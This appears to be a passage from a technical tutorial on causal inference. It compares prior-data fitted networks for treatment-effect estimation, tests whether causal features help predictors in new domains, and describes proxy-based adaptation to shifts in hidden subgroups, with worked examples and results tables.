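The developers of these networks disagree about hidden confounding. Ma, Frauen and colleagues (2025), who introduced CausalFM in *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, argue that analysts should first use their knowledge of the field to decide which setting they are in, and then choose the network trained for it. They object that Do-PFN's prior mixes SCMs that fit the same data but imply different effects, so its estimate may never converge to the true effect.

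Robertson and colleagues accept that their prior doesn't guarantee identification. They want their network, Do-PFN, to give a wider distribution when the data don't determine the effect. They tested it on six kinds of causal graph, with 100 simulated datasets for each. On the graph with an unobserved confounder, Do-PFN's distributions were wide and well calibrated, and its estimates were more accurate than those of the other methods. Robertson and colleagues suggest that such data can still contain information about the causal structure that rules out some effects. This information depends on how the simulator's equations add noise to each variable, so it is only as reliable as that assumption about noise.

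Across the six graphs, Do-PFN did about as well as methods that were given the true graph. But the test datasets came from the same kind of simulator as the training data, which is the most favourable case for a pretrained network. The paper also used two real datasets, on smartphone sales and law school grades, but the "true" effects there came from a model fitted to an agreed causal graph.

Later networks are designed to depend less on a fixed prior. Stith and colleagues describe one that accepts partial knowledge of the causal graph, such as which variables cause which others, and another that uses an instrumental variable to return a range of possible effects.

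### Results on shared benchmarks

Stith and colleagues compared the three networks on data based on the Lalonde job-training study. The features are real and the outcomes are simulated from them, so there is no hidden confounding. The data come in two versions, with comparison groups from different US surveys (CPS and PSID). The T-learner represents the conventional methods here. PEHE, the typical error in a person's estimated effect, is measured in thousands of dollars, and the error in the average effect is given as a fraction of the true effect.

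| Method | PEHE, CPS | PEHE, PSID | Error in average effect, CPS | Error in average effect, PSID | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 8.97 | 14.00 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 18 |
| Do-PFN | 11.96 | 20.20 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 115 |
| CausalFM | 12.34 | 22.27 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 31 |
| Tuned T-learner | 9.04 | 13.65 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 1,803 |

CausalPFN is about as accurate as the tuned T-learner, even though it never trained on these data. Do-PFN and CausalFM do much worse. Their estimates of the average effect shrink almost to zero, so CausalFM's relative error of 0.94 means that it recovers about 6% of the effect. The choice of causal setting can't fully explain these errors, because the comparison used CausalFM's network for measured confounders, so other features of the prior or the training must also contribute.

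The difference in speed is real but depends partly on how the test was set up. The researchers gave each component of the conventional methods 15 minutes of automatic tuning. The T-learner has two components, one for each treatment group, which accounts for its half hour. Jesse Cresswell, who wrote the tutorial with two others, also helped to develop CausalPFN.

A less favourable comparison comes from *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026), which also tested TabPFN inside a DR-learner, a standard estimator that combines predictions of the outcome with predictions of who gets treated. These are the errors in the default versions of two settings:

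| Method | Measured confounders | Front-door |
|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 0.208 | 0.485 |
| Do-PFN | 0.360 | 0.368 |
| CausalFM | 0.233 | 0.551 |
| TabPFN in a DR-learner | 0.143 | – |
| Network with the front-door formula | – | 0.227 |

When the confounders were measured, a standard estimator using a general-purpose predictor beat all three causal networks. In the front-door setting, an ordinary network combined with the right formula also beat all three. CausalPFN's error more than doubled outside the setting it was trained on, while Do-PFN's hardly changed, as one might expect from its mixed prior. But Do-PFN wasn't very accurate in either setting.

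### Intervals that miss the average effect

A 95% interval should contain the true effect in about 95% of datasets, a proportion called its coverage. In *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, Mourao, Hajage and colleagues (2026) checked this with simulations based on two sets of patient records, one on pancreatitis after an endoscopic procedure and the other on breast cancer. For every combination of confounders, they calculated how often real patients received the treatment and how often they had the outcome, then drew artificial patients with the same probabilities. The networks received all the confounders and overlap held, so CausalPFN's causal assumptions were satisfied.

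In the pancreatitis simulations, where the true effect was about six percentage points in size, CausalPFN gave these results:

| Patients | Average error (points) | Width of 95% interval (points) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.0 | 14.2 | 76% |
| 500 | 3.1 | 9.1 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 6.5 | 54% |

Coverage fell as patients were added because the interval narrowed while the bias stayed at about three points. A raw comparison of treated and untreated patients was off by six points, so CausalPFN removed only about half of the confounding bias. Ordinary logistic regression with the backdoor formula had 94.5% coverage at 1,000 patients.

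In the breast cancer simulations, CausalPFN removed most of the bias, but coverage at 1,000 patients was only 68%. When the researchers shifted the intervals to cancel the remaining bias, coverage rose only to 74%, so the intervals were also too narrow.

TabPFN did better when Mourao and colleagues used it to estimate treatment probabilities and weighted the patients accordingly. Coverage at 1,000 patients was 95% for pancreatitis and 91% for breast cancer. But each dataset took between one and a half and just over two hours, compared with about ten seconds for CausalPFN, because getting an interval meant repeating the analysis on 599 resamples of it.

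### Priors with too little confounding

Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, offer an explanation for biases of this kind. They measured the confounding in a simulated dataset as

Δ = true average effect − raw difference between the groups

For the two equally good drugs, where the raw difference was −24, Δ would be 24 before any rescaling. They drew 512 datasets from each network's prior and found that Δ was usually close to zero. In a randomly generated SCM, the features that influence the treatment often don't influence the outcome, so there is little confounding. A network trained on such data will tend to treat the raw difference as the effect.

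If the prior includes some strongly confounded datasets, enough data can still overcome this tendency, but the bias may shrink too slowly. Quadrupling the number of patients roughly halves the width of an interval, so if the bias shrinks by less than half each time, the interval will eventually exclude the truth. Melnychuk and colleagues therefore want what they call frequentist consistency, meaning that in large samples the network's whole distribution for the average effect matches that of an efficient conventional estimator. This is stricter than requiring the estimate to approach the right answer.

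Their correction uses the network's errors on the outcomes that the hospital did observe. For drug A, it is

corrected average = average prediction + average of [took A] · (outcome − prediction) / P(took A | features)

where [took A] is 1 for patients on A and 0 for everyone else. Suppose a network ignores wealth and predicts a blood sugar of 128 for everyone on A and 152 for everyone on B. Affluent patients on A make up 40% of the population, score 8 below the prediction and had an 80% chance of getting A. Poorer patients on A make up 10%, score 32 above it and had a 20% chance. The correction is

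0.4 × (−8)/0.8 + 0.1 × 32/0.2 = −4 + 16 = 12

which raises A's average from 128 to 140. The same calculation lowers B's from 152 to 140, and the false effect of 24 disappears. The outcome predictions were wrong throughout, but the treatment probabilities were right, and that was enough.

The method corrects a whole distribution by applying this formula to many plausible versions of the outcome and treatment models. A PFN doesn't supply these versions, because it gives a separate distribution for each patient, not one for the model as a whole. The researchers generate them by drawing new records from the network's predictions, updating the predictions, and repeating this 100 times. None of the causal networks estimates treatment probabilities, so the researchers use TabPFN for those.

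On 77 ACIC 2016 datasets, Melnychuk and colleagues compared two corrected and two uncorrected versions of TabPFN. A corrected version came closest to the conventional estimator's distribution in 71% of runs and had the best-calibrated intervals on 57% of datasets. The correction made less difference to CausalPFN, perhaps because the confounding in these datasets resembles its prior. In simulations with more than about 5,000 training records, the conditions for the correction began to fail because TabPFN estimated treatment probabilities near 0 and 1 poorly. They conclude that current PFNs are mainly useful for medium-sized datasets.

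### Adding up patients as if their errors were independent

A second problem is that CausalPFN's interval for the average effect treats the errors in its predictions for different patients as independent, which they aren't. It predicts each patient's effect separately and combines independent draws from these predictions. If the network is wrong about how the drug works, its estimates may be too high for nearly everyone, and averaging over more patients won't cancel the shared part of the error.

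Schulman, Bynum and Wald (2026), in *Unit-Level Aggregation Breaks Coverage in Causal Foundation Models*, derive an approximate formula for the coverage of a 95% interval for k patients:

coverage = 2Φ(1.96 · √(m / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))) − 1

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between the errors on two patients. m is the variance the network outputs for one patient divided by its actual squared error, so the individual intervals have the right width when m = 1.

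On ACIC 2016, CausalPFN's intervals for individual patients are too wide (m = 1.63), so their coverage is above 95%. The correlation is only 0.02, but with all 4,802 patients the denominator is 1 + 4,801 × 0.02, or about 97, which makes the interval for the average roughly an eighth as wide as it should be. The formula predicts 20% coverage, and the interval contained the true average in 8 of 40 datasets.

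Those intervals used CausalPFN's optional calibration, which adjusts the widths for individual patients. Without it, coverage was 18 out of 40. Calibration made coverage of the average worse here because the individual intervals had been too wide, which had hidden part of the problem. Melnychuk and colleagues describe CausalPFN as often well calibrated on the same collection of datasets, but their percentages only show which version of a method did best, and that version could still have poor coverage.

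Schulman and colleagues added two small networks to CausalPFN, leaving its own weights unchanged. One draws a single hidden variable for the whole group and predicts every patient's effect from it, so the errors can be correlated across patients. The other predicts the group's average effect directly. Over six benchmarks, the new intervals contained the full-sample average effect in 89% and 90% of datasets, compared with 53% for CausalPFN. On ACIC 2016, they did so in only 78% and 71%. On three of the six benchmarks, the added networks were less accurate than CausalPFN at predicting individual patients' effects. They also can't remove a bias that all the patients share, such as the three-point bias in the pancreatitis simulations.

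### Choosing an estimator from the data

Another response is to let the dataset determine the method. *Data-informed Adaptation of Foundation Models for Causal Effect Estimation* argues that pretraining hides which assumptions a network relies on for a given dataset. Its MoE-Learner uses TabPFN without causal pretraining.

MoE-Learner describes each patient in four ways. Three are the internal representations TabPFN forms when it predicts the outcome from the features and treatment, the treatment from the features, and the outcome from the features alone. The fourth is the standardised features. For each description, the method finds the most similar patients on each drug and compares their outcomes to estimate the treatment effect.

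It then chooses among the four with a variogram, a tool from geology that shows how quickly measurements diverge as the distance between them grows. If patients close together under one description also have similar outcomes, that description is probably a good basis for matching. This requires neither knowing the true effects nor setting patients aside for validation. MoE-Learner had the best average rank across IHDP, ACIC and Lalonde, and it chose different descriptions for different datasets.

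The variogram can help researchers choose an estimator, but it can't reveal a hidden confounder. The two worlds in the postcode example have the same records and therefore the same variogram.

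## Testing whether causal features help predictors in new domains

The methods so far estimate the effects of treatments. Researchers also hope that causal knowledge will keep ordinary predictions accurate under dataset shift. Suppose one hospital trains a model to predict skin cancer, and a second hospital with different patients wants to use it. The model could use both causes of the disease, such as sun exposure, and its symptoms. If sunlight damages skin the same way everywhere but symptoms look different on different skin tones, a model that uses only the causes might do better at the second hospital.

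The studies in this section test that idea by choosing a predictor's features according to their causal role. None of them uses an estimated treatment effect, so they don't show whether effect estimates carry over to new domains. Prediction and effect estimation also call for different features. High blood pressure helps predict who has diabetes, but an analyst estimating the effect of exercise on diabetes shouldn't adjust for it, because diabetes raises blood pressure.

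### The worst-case argument

A small model of skin cancer from Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, shows why causes might be the safer choice. Let X₁ be genetic predisposition, X₂ sun exposure, Y the severity of the disease, and X₃ and X₄ two symptoms:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise

X₃ = Y + noise

X₄ = Y + noise

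Every noise term has variance 1. At the first hospital, the best prediction from all four features is (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄)/3, with a mean squared error of 1/3. The best prediction from the causes alone is X₁ + X₂, with an error of 1, so leaving out the symptoms triples the error.

Suppose the same severity of disease produces X₃ readings that are higher by t at the second hospital. The four-feature prediction is then too high by t/3, and its error rises to 1/3 + t²/9. The error from the causes alone is still 1, so the causes-only predictor has the lower error once t exceeds about 2.4. Patients at the second hospital may also have had more sun, but this doesn't increase the error of either prediction, because their disease changes along with it.

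Now imagine an opponent who can change the features as much as she likes but can't change how Y responds to its causes. Any weight on a symptom lets her make the error as large as she wants, and so does leaving out a cause. The predictor that uses all the direct causes therefore has the lowest worst-case error:

θ_causal = argmin over θ of sup over Q of E_Q[ loss(Y, f_θ(X)) ]

Q ranges over every distribution that setting the features could produce. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) gives the linear version. According to *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023), Nicolai Meinshausen showed that no other predictor does as well in the linear case.

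The result depends on several assumptions:

- The features include every direct cause of Y.
- No unmeasured variable influences both those causes and Y.
- The equation for Y, including its noise, is the same in the new domain.
- The features can change by any amount.

If the last assumption fails, the causal predictor's error stays the same, but another predictor may have a lower error. At t = 1, for example, the four-feature predictor's error is 0.44, while the causal predictor's is 1.

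A predictor can also be stable when it uses features that aren't causes. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, call a set of features invariant if the distribution of Y given those features is the same in every domain. They prove that regressing on an invariant set gives the lowest worst-case error over all domains that share the invariance. If the second symptom, X₄, looks the same at both hospitals, then X₁, X₂ and X₄ form an invariant set with an error of 1/2, half the error from using the causes alone. Someone who doesn't know which symptoms are stable has to use only the causes. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) adds that the largest stable set is not always the most robust one.

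An analyst can test invariance across training domains but has to assume that it will hold in a new one, because training data can't establish this. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues think one can't prove anything useful about unseen domains without some assumption of this kind.

They also look at average error, which matters more to most users than worst-case error. In their example, the strength of the link between the outcome and a symptom varies randomly across domains. If the average strength is zero, the invariant model has a lower expected error than a model trained on pooled data with every feature. If the average isn't zero, this is true only when the strength varies enough.

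### Searching for invariant predictors

In practice the analyst often doesn't know the causes. The economist Trygve Haavelmo pointed out in the 1940s that predictions from direct causes stay valid when other parts of a system change. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this around and used invariance to look for causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction (ICP), has three steps:

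1. For each subset of the features, test whether the relationship between Y and the subset is the same in every training domain.
2. Keep the subsets that pass.
3. Return only the features that appear in all of them.

If the equation for Y is the same in every training domain, and no hidden variable confounds it, ICP returns only direct causes with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The analyst doesn't need to know what changed between the domains. However, ICP may return very few variables. If the domains are identical, every subset of variables can pass the test, including the empty one, and ICP then returns no variables.

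Finding only some of the causes can be dangerous for prediction. Kostin and colleagues describe two training hospitals that differ only in genetic predisposition, X₁. Every subset containing X₁ passes the test, so ICP returns X₁ alone. X₁ is a true cause, but a prediction from it alone will fail at a hospital whose patients get more sun.

Testing subsets also doesn't work for images, where the features are pixels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of telling cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, so a network may learn to recognise grass and then miss a cow on a beach. But if 80% of the cows in one collection stand on grass and 90% in another, the link between cows and grass varies in strength, and a method could use this variation to rule grass out.

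Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), trains a network to find a representation of the image for which one and the same final layer is the best choice in every training domain. The practical version minimises

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ]

Rᵉ is the average error in domain e, and Φ is the network's prediction. If multiplying the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the error in some domain, the slope of that domain's error with respect to the multiplier isn't zero at 1, so the penalty is positive.

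Their numerical example has one cause, X₁, and one consequence, X₂:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

In one training domain σ² is 10 and in the other it is 20. Regressing Y on both features gives X₂ a weight of 0.91 in the first domain and 0.95 in the second. Regressing Y on X₁ alone gives a weight of 1 in both. IRM is designed to find predictors like the one that uses X₁ alone. ICP would reject that predictor because it requires the whole distribution of Y given X₁ to match across domains, and the noise in Y differs between them.

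IRM doesn't reliably find such predictors. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analyse data that mix stable features with features whose link to the label varies by domain. When the mixing is linear, the best solution to IRM's objective ignores the unstable features only if there are more training domains than unstable features. With fewer domains, a predictor that uses only unstable features can satisfy the objective and have a lower training error than one that uses only stable features. Having enough domains is difficult for image data, which could have hundreds of unstable features but only a handful of domains.

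When the mixing is nonlinear, a network can nearly satisfy the IRM objective and match the ideal predictor on the training domains, yet behave like an ordinary network in domains that are different enough, where IRM was meant to help. If the unstable correlations reverse in those domains, the network's accuracy falls almost to zero.

### The 16 tasks of Nastl and Hardt

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) avoided the search problem by choosing the causal features by hand, using published research and a medical practitioner's advice. They used 16 classification tasks, 14 of them from TableShift, a benchmark of tables whose records come from several domains. The tasks include predicting whether someone receives food stamps, earns above a threshold, votes, or dies in hospital.

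They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the target and the reverse is hard to argue. A larger set, which they called arguably causal, adds features that plausibly affect the target and features for which the influence may run both ways. Anti-causal features are consequences of the target. In the diabetes task, where people's race defines the domains, they sorted the 25 features like this:

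| Group | Number | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4 | Sex, education, marital status, former smoking |
| Arguably causal (includes the 4 above) | 17 | Obesity, diet, alcohol, exercise, current smoking, mental health and others |
| Anti-causal | 6 | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease, heart attack, stroke, health insurance |

Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. Health insurance counts as a consequence because the cost of treatment encourages people with diabetes to buy it.

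The causal sets are often tiny. In the hospital mortality task, 5 of 7,491 features are causal and 1,445 are arguably causal.

For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of models, including boosted decision trees such as XGBoost, several neural networks for tabular data, and methods designed to handle dataset shift. They gave each method 50 rounds of tuning and chose its settings by accuracy on held-out records from the training domains, since a real user would have no labels from the new domain. The main results required about 42,000 trained models.

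Models using all the features had the highest accuracy, within the margin of error, in all 16 tasks, both in the training domains and in the new ones. Models using the arguably causal features were also more accurate than those using only the causal features in all 16 tasks. In seven tasks, the models using only causal features did little more than predict the most common label for everyone.

Models using only the causal features started with lower accuracy, and they usually didn't lose less of it on moving to a new domain. In seven tasks, the loss was significantly smaller with all the features than with the causal ones. The causal features did better only for hospital mortality, where their models again predicted the most common label, and a constant prediction has little accuracy to lose. In 15 tasks, the losses with all features and with arguably causal features were indistinguishable.

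Five tasks had anti-causal features. Used alone, these features predicted no better than a constant in the training domains, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Yet adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, used the same three nested sets of features on some of these tasks, which gives an idea of the size of the differences. These are XGBoost's average accuracies:

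| Features | Training domains | New domains | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% | 11.3 |
| Arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% | 8.1 |
| All | 85.2% | 77.0% | 8.2 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from moving to the arguably causal features, so the evidence against choosing causes very strictly is much stronger than the evidence for adding every feature. Reddy and colleagues averaged over five random settings instead of tuning, and found that an ordinary neural network did slightly better in new domains with the arguably causal features (73.8%) than with all features (73.3%).

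#### Causal learning and causal discovery

Eight of the 16 tasks had enough training domains for methods that learn from differences between domains. Nastl and Hardt ran IRM and four other causally motivated methods on these tasks, with all the features available. None of the methods improved on standard models trained on the arguably causal features in any task. Their accuracy was mostly between that of these models and that of standard models trained on the causal features. Nastl and Hardt suggest that the methods may have found representations resembling the hand-picked features, or may just predict poorly.

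They also tried to learn the causes from the data. ICP returned at least one cause in only one of the six tasks where they tried it. Two older algorithms, PC and FCI, infer a causal graph from which variables are independent of each other given the rest. PC returned causes in 4 of 14 tasks and FCI in 1. For unemployment, PC selected occupation and the number of weeks worked in the past year, though weeks worked is more plausibly a result of unemployment than a cause. The arguably causal features gave better predictions in every case.

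The causal labels could be wrong, so Nastl and Hardt checked whether moving a single feature in or out of a set would change the conclusion. They also trained models on 500 random subsets of the features for each task. Subsets beat the full set in only one task, predicting whether a pupil will answer a question correctly, and all of those subsets left out the skill that the question tests. That skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, so this exception doesn't favour causal features either.

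Nastl and Hardt conclude that the theorem's assumptions probably fail in tables like these, not that the theorem is wrong, and that researchers who promote causal methods should produce real benchmarks on which those methods do better. They suggest that using every feature works because, if two domains differ only in how common each kind of person is, the best predictor for one is also the best for the other, and modern methods get close to it. They also question whether causal relationships are as stable as the theory supposes. For example, smaller classes improved teaching results in Tennessee but had much less effect in California.

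### Stable symptoms and shifting causes

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined the three tasks where causal features underperformed by the most: income, public health insurance and voting. They took Nastl and Hardt's published plots of concept shift for each feature and coloured them by causal label. Many non-causal features barely shifted, while many of the features that shifted most were ones Nastl and Hardt had called causal, such as race and place of birth in the income task and age in the insurance task.

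Machlanski and colleagues conclude that some labels must be wrong or that there are unmeasured confounders. Another possibility is that the analyst left out some direct causes. The theorem guarantees stability only given all the direct causes together, and Peters and colleagues note that the relationship can change when some are missing. For example, place of birth might predict income differently in two states because the migrants to each have different kinds of training, even if training pays equally well in both. In any of these cases, the tasks didn't meet the theorem's conditions. They had unstable "causes" and stable non-causal features, so it's unsurprising that predictors did better with all the features.

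A small simulation shows the opposite case. Machlanski and colleagues generated data from

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of non-causal ones, and s is 1 in training. (Taken literally the equation makes r a cause of y too, so it is better to read it as a description of correlations.) When s was also 1 in the test data, the model with all the features won. When they changed s to −1, so that the correlations reversed, the causal model won.

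We can work out where the lead changes hands. Suppose x and r are unrelated and the noise has variance 1, and let B be the variance of b·r. With plenty of data, the errors are

All features: 1 + (1 − s)²·B

Causal feature only: 1 + s²·B

With B = 1, the full model has an error of 1 if nothing changes and 5 if the correlations reverse, while the causal model has an error of 2 either way. Both have an error of 1.25 at s = 0.5. If the correlations disappear, at s = 0, the causal model has an error of 1 and the full model has an error of 2. In this set-up, the causal model therefore has the lower error whenever the correlations fall below half their strength in training, even if they don't reverse.

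In *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) derive a similar condition for judging benchmarks. A dataset is a reliable test of causal representations when the non-causal correlations reverse in the new domain or become noisy enough. In such datasets, models with higher accuracy in the training domains don't consistently have higher accuracy in the new one. If the two accuracies rise together, the benchmark is unlikely to show an advantage for causal features, however good they are. This condition answers Nastl and Hardt's theoretical puzzle but not their practical point, since their 16 tasks use real shifts of the kind that users of such models face.

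Reddy and colleagues attribute the result to hidden confounders whose distribution differs between domains, with non-causal features acting as proxies for them. For example, a state's economic policy might affect both household income and who gets food stamps. In their simulations, adding proxies for the hidden variable reduced the error. Their evidence that this happens in the real tasks is weaker. They measured concept shift as the information that the domain adds about the label once the features are known, and reported values of around 2 for seven of eight tasks. For a yes-or-no label, this can't exceed 1 bit, so the estimates must be too high. They also relied on GPT-4o to suggest what the hidden confounders might be.

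### A few labels from the new domain

All of this assumes that the user has no outcomes from the new domain, but she could often collect a few. Kostin and colleagues ask whether causal knowledge helps a hospital that has many records from elsewhere and known outcomes for a small number, n, of its own patients.

Here causal knowledge supplies several candidate feature sets. In the skin-cancer example, suppose an analyst knows the graph and knows that the first symptom shifts, but isn't sure whether the second does. She would list {X₁, X₂} and {X₁, X₂, X₄}. She then trains a linear model for each set on the old records, adds the model that uses every feature, and chooses the one that predicts best for the new patients.

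The obvious way to decide is to pick the candidate with the lowest error on the new patients. In general this works reliably only if the gap between the best candidate's true error and the others' is at least about

√( log(number of candidates) / n )

Kostin and colleagues' procedure copes with much smaller gaps. It first trains a model on half of the new patients alone and throws out candidates whose predictions are too far from that model's. If none survive, it returns the new model. Otherwise it uses the other half to combine the surviving candidates into a weighted average, drops those that are far from the average, and repeats. It can find the best candidate when the gaps exceed about

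log(number of surviving candidates) / n

For eight candidates and 100 patients, ignoring constants, the first formula gives 0.14 and the second 0.02. The guarantee holds only if there are enough old records, the new patients' features are not too unlike the old patients', and n is at least roughly proportional to the number of features. The best candidate must also be nearly as good as the best linear model for the new hospital. Whatever the gaps are, the procedure does about as well as training on the new patients alone, or better.

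No method can do much better than this. Suppose two candidates' errors differ by Δ, and n is smaller than some constant divided by Δ. Kostin and colleagues prove that for any method, even one with unlimited old records, there are hospitals where it has a fixed chance of an error at least Δ/8 above the best possible. A method that has to choose one of the two candidates can choose the worse one, but this raises the error only by Δ, which is small when the candidates are too close to tell apart. The proof covers two candidates, and it is an open question whether longer lists need the extra factor of log(number of candidates).

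In the skin-cancer example, the gap between the two models' errors depends on t, the distance the first symptom has shifted. The stable set {X₁, X₂, X₄} has an error of 1/2 and the full model has an error of 1/3 + t²/9, so the full model is better until t reaches about 1.2. The full model is ahead by 0.06 at t = 1, and the stable set is ahead by 1.6 at t = 4. The hospital therefore needs about 29 times as many patients to tell the two apart at t = 1 as at t = 4.

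Kostin and colleagues simulated this with four and with eight new patients, and with three lists of candidates. One list used full causal knowledge, one used what an analyst could learn by comparing two old hospitals, and one used no causal knowledge and contained all 16 subsets of the features. After small shifts, the procedure correctly chose the full model from all three lists. After large shifts, it chose the stable set from all three, because even four patients were enough to rule out the bad candidates. Causal knowledge made the most difference after medium-sized shifts. With four patients, the procedure then did worse than the stable set, and the longer the list, the worse it did. With eight patients, much of the difference disappeared.

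This fits the theory, which applies to any list of candidate predictors, whether or not their features are causes. Causal knowledge helps by keeping the list short without excluding the good predictors, and it matters less once a few labels are enough to do this.

Kostin and colleagues also tested the procedure on real data. In one test, they used a light tunnel, a laboratory device whose parts researchers can deliberately change. They trained on three sets of conditions and used a new one as the target. The candidates were the feature sets that had passed an invariance test across the training conditions. In the other test, they predicted the activity of one human gene from nine others. No set of genes passed the invariance test, probably because unmeasured genes confound the system, so they used all 512 subsets as candidates. The gene experiment therefore tests their way of choosing between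 predictors, but not the value of causal knowledge.

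## Adapting predictors when a hidden variable shifts

Reddy and colleagues attributed the results on the 16 tasks to differences between domains in hidden variables that influence both the features and the outcome. If the mechanisms stay the same and only the mix of people changes, methods for handling hidden confounders apply directly to dataset shift.

### The same mechanisms with a different mix of patients

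Suppose a hospital wants to predict high blood sugar, Y, from a patient's postcode, X. The hidden variable U is whether the patient is poor. Postcode matches wealth 90% of the time, as before. Blood sugar is high in 80% of poor patients and 20% of affluent ones, wherever they live. Half the patients are poor at the first hospital, and 90% are poor at a second.

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
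|---|---|---|
| Poor patients, among those in affluent postcodes | 10% | 50% |
| High blood sugar in affluent postcodes | 26% | 50% |
| High blood sugar in poor postcodes | 74% | 79% |

For patients from affluent postcodes, the risk is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26 at the first hospital and 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50 at the second. A model from the first hospital would therefore underestimate these patients' risk at the second by almost half.

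The relationship between postcode and blood sugar has changed, so this isn't covariate shift. It isn't label shift either, because among patients with high blood sugar, the share living in affluent postcodes falls from 26% to 12%. Under label shift, the share of patients with high blood sugar changes, but the mix of features among those patients stays the same. An analyst who assumed label shift would calculate that 117% of the second hospital's patients have high blood sugar, which is impossible.

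*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) points out that a changed mechanism, a shifted hidden confounder and selection bias can all look the same statistically but need different remedies. In this example the hospital only has to learn the new mix of patients, whereas it would have to learn affluent patients' new risk if their diets had become worse.

### Recovering the hidden groups

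Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, show how to do this without any outcomes from the second hospital. Writing p for the first hospital and q for the second, their formula is

q(Y | X) ∝ Σᵤ p(Y | X, U = u) · p(U = u | X) · q(U = u) / p(U = u)

The last ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for poor patients and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for affluent ones. In affluent postcodes, poor patients get a weight of 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.18 and affluent patients get 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The weights are equal, so the predicted risk is 0.50, which is correct.

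We can calculate the new mix from postcodes alone. At the second hospital, 82% of patients live in poor postcodes. If a share s of all its patients are poor, then 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.82, so s = 0.9. A third hospital would only have to repeat this calculation, without retraining the model.

The formula also requires knowing how postcode and blood sugar depend on wealth. This is easy if the first hospital recorded wealth. Otherwise it needs more variables, such as private insurance, W. As before, insurance matches wealth 80% of the time and is otherwise unrelated to postcode and blood sugar. These are the expected numbers among 1,000 patients at the first hospital:

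| Postcode and insurance | All patients | High blood sugar | High blood sugar minus 80% of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, uninsured | 370 | 290 | −6 |
| Poor, insured | 130 | 80 | −24 |
| Affluent, uninsured | 130 | 50 | −54 |
| Affluent, insured | 370 | 80 | −216 |

Since 80% of poor patients have high blood sugar, they cancel out of the last column, leaving only affluent patients. Among them, postcode and insurance are unrelated, so −6/−24 equals −54/−216. The analyst doesn't know the 80% figure in advance, but she can search for percentages that make the two ratios equal. Only 80% and 20% do, and these are the rates of high blood sugar in the two hidden groups. From the last column, she also learns that 30/300, or 10%, of affluent patients live in poor postcodes. She doesn't learn which group is poor, but the prediction doesn't depend on that. With more groups, the search becomes an eigenvalue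 problem.

The calculation works because postcode itself has no effect on blood sugar. Features often do affect the outcome, so Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also require a concept variable, C, that carries the whole of this effect. If X is a raw health record, C might be a doctor's summary of it. The analyst then compares patients with the same C. Only the first hospital has to record C and W. The main assumptions are:

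- Only the mix of hidden groups changes between hospitals.
- Within each hidden group, the features affect the outcome only through the concepts, and the proxy is unrelated to everything else.
- The number of hidden groups is finite, and the features and the proxy vary enough to distinguish them.
- Every group at the second hospital also occurs at the first, and the groups have different outcome rates even when their concepts are the same.

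Alabdulmohsin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can usually test these assumptions, because U is hidden. They tried the method on simulated data in which one hidden group grew from 10% to 90% of the population. The measure is AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5:

| Method | AUROC in the new domain |
|---|---|
| Correction for covariate shift | 0.327 |
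| Autoencoder without the causal structure | 0.673 |
| Standard training | 0.686 |
| Autoencoder with the causal structure | 0.813 |
| The formula, with U recorded in the old domain | 0.917 |
| Training on outcomes from the new domain | 0.919 |

In a simulation designed to make standard training fail, the method recovers about half of what standard training loses. A version based on eigenvalues did worse than standard training when the proxy was very noisy. The researchers also found their autoencoder hard to tune, and they cite Rissanen and Marttinen's criticisms of CEVAE.

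### Adapting without recovering the groups

Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, use bridge functions instead, so they never have to estimate U. In the example, the bridge gives a score of a to uninsured patients and b to insured ones, and the scores must add up to the number of patients with high blood sugar in each kind of postcode:

370a + 130b = 370

130a + 370b = 130

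The solution is a = 1 and b = 0, which is this simple only because insurance happens to follow wealth as closely as blood sugar does. The predicted risk is the average score, which in affluent postcodes is the share of patients without insurance. At the second hospital that share is half, so the prediction is again 0.50.

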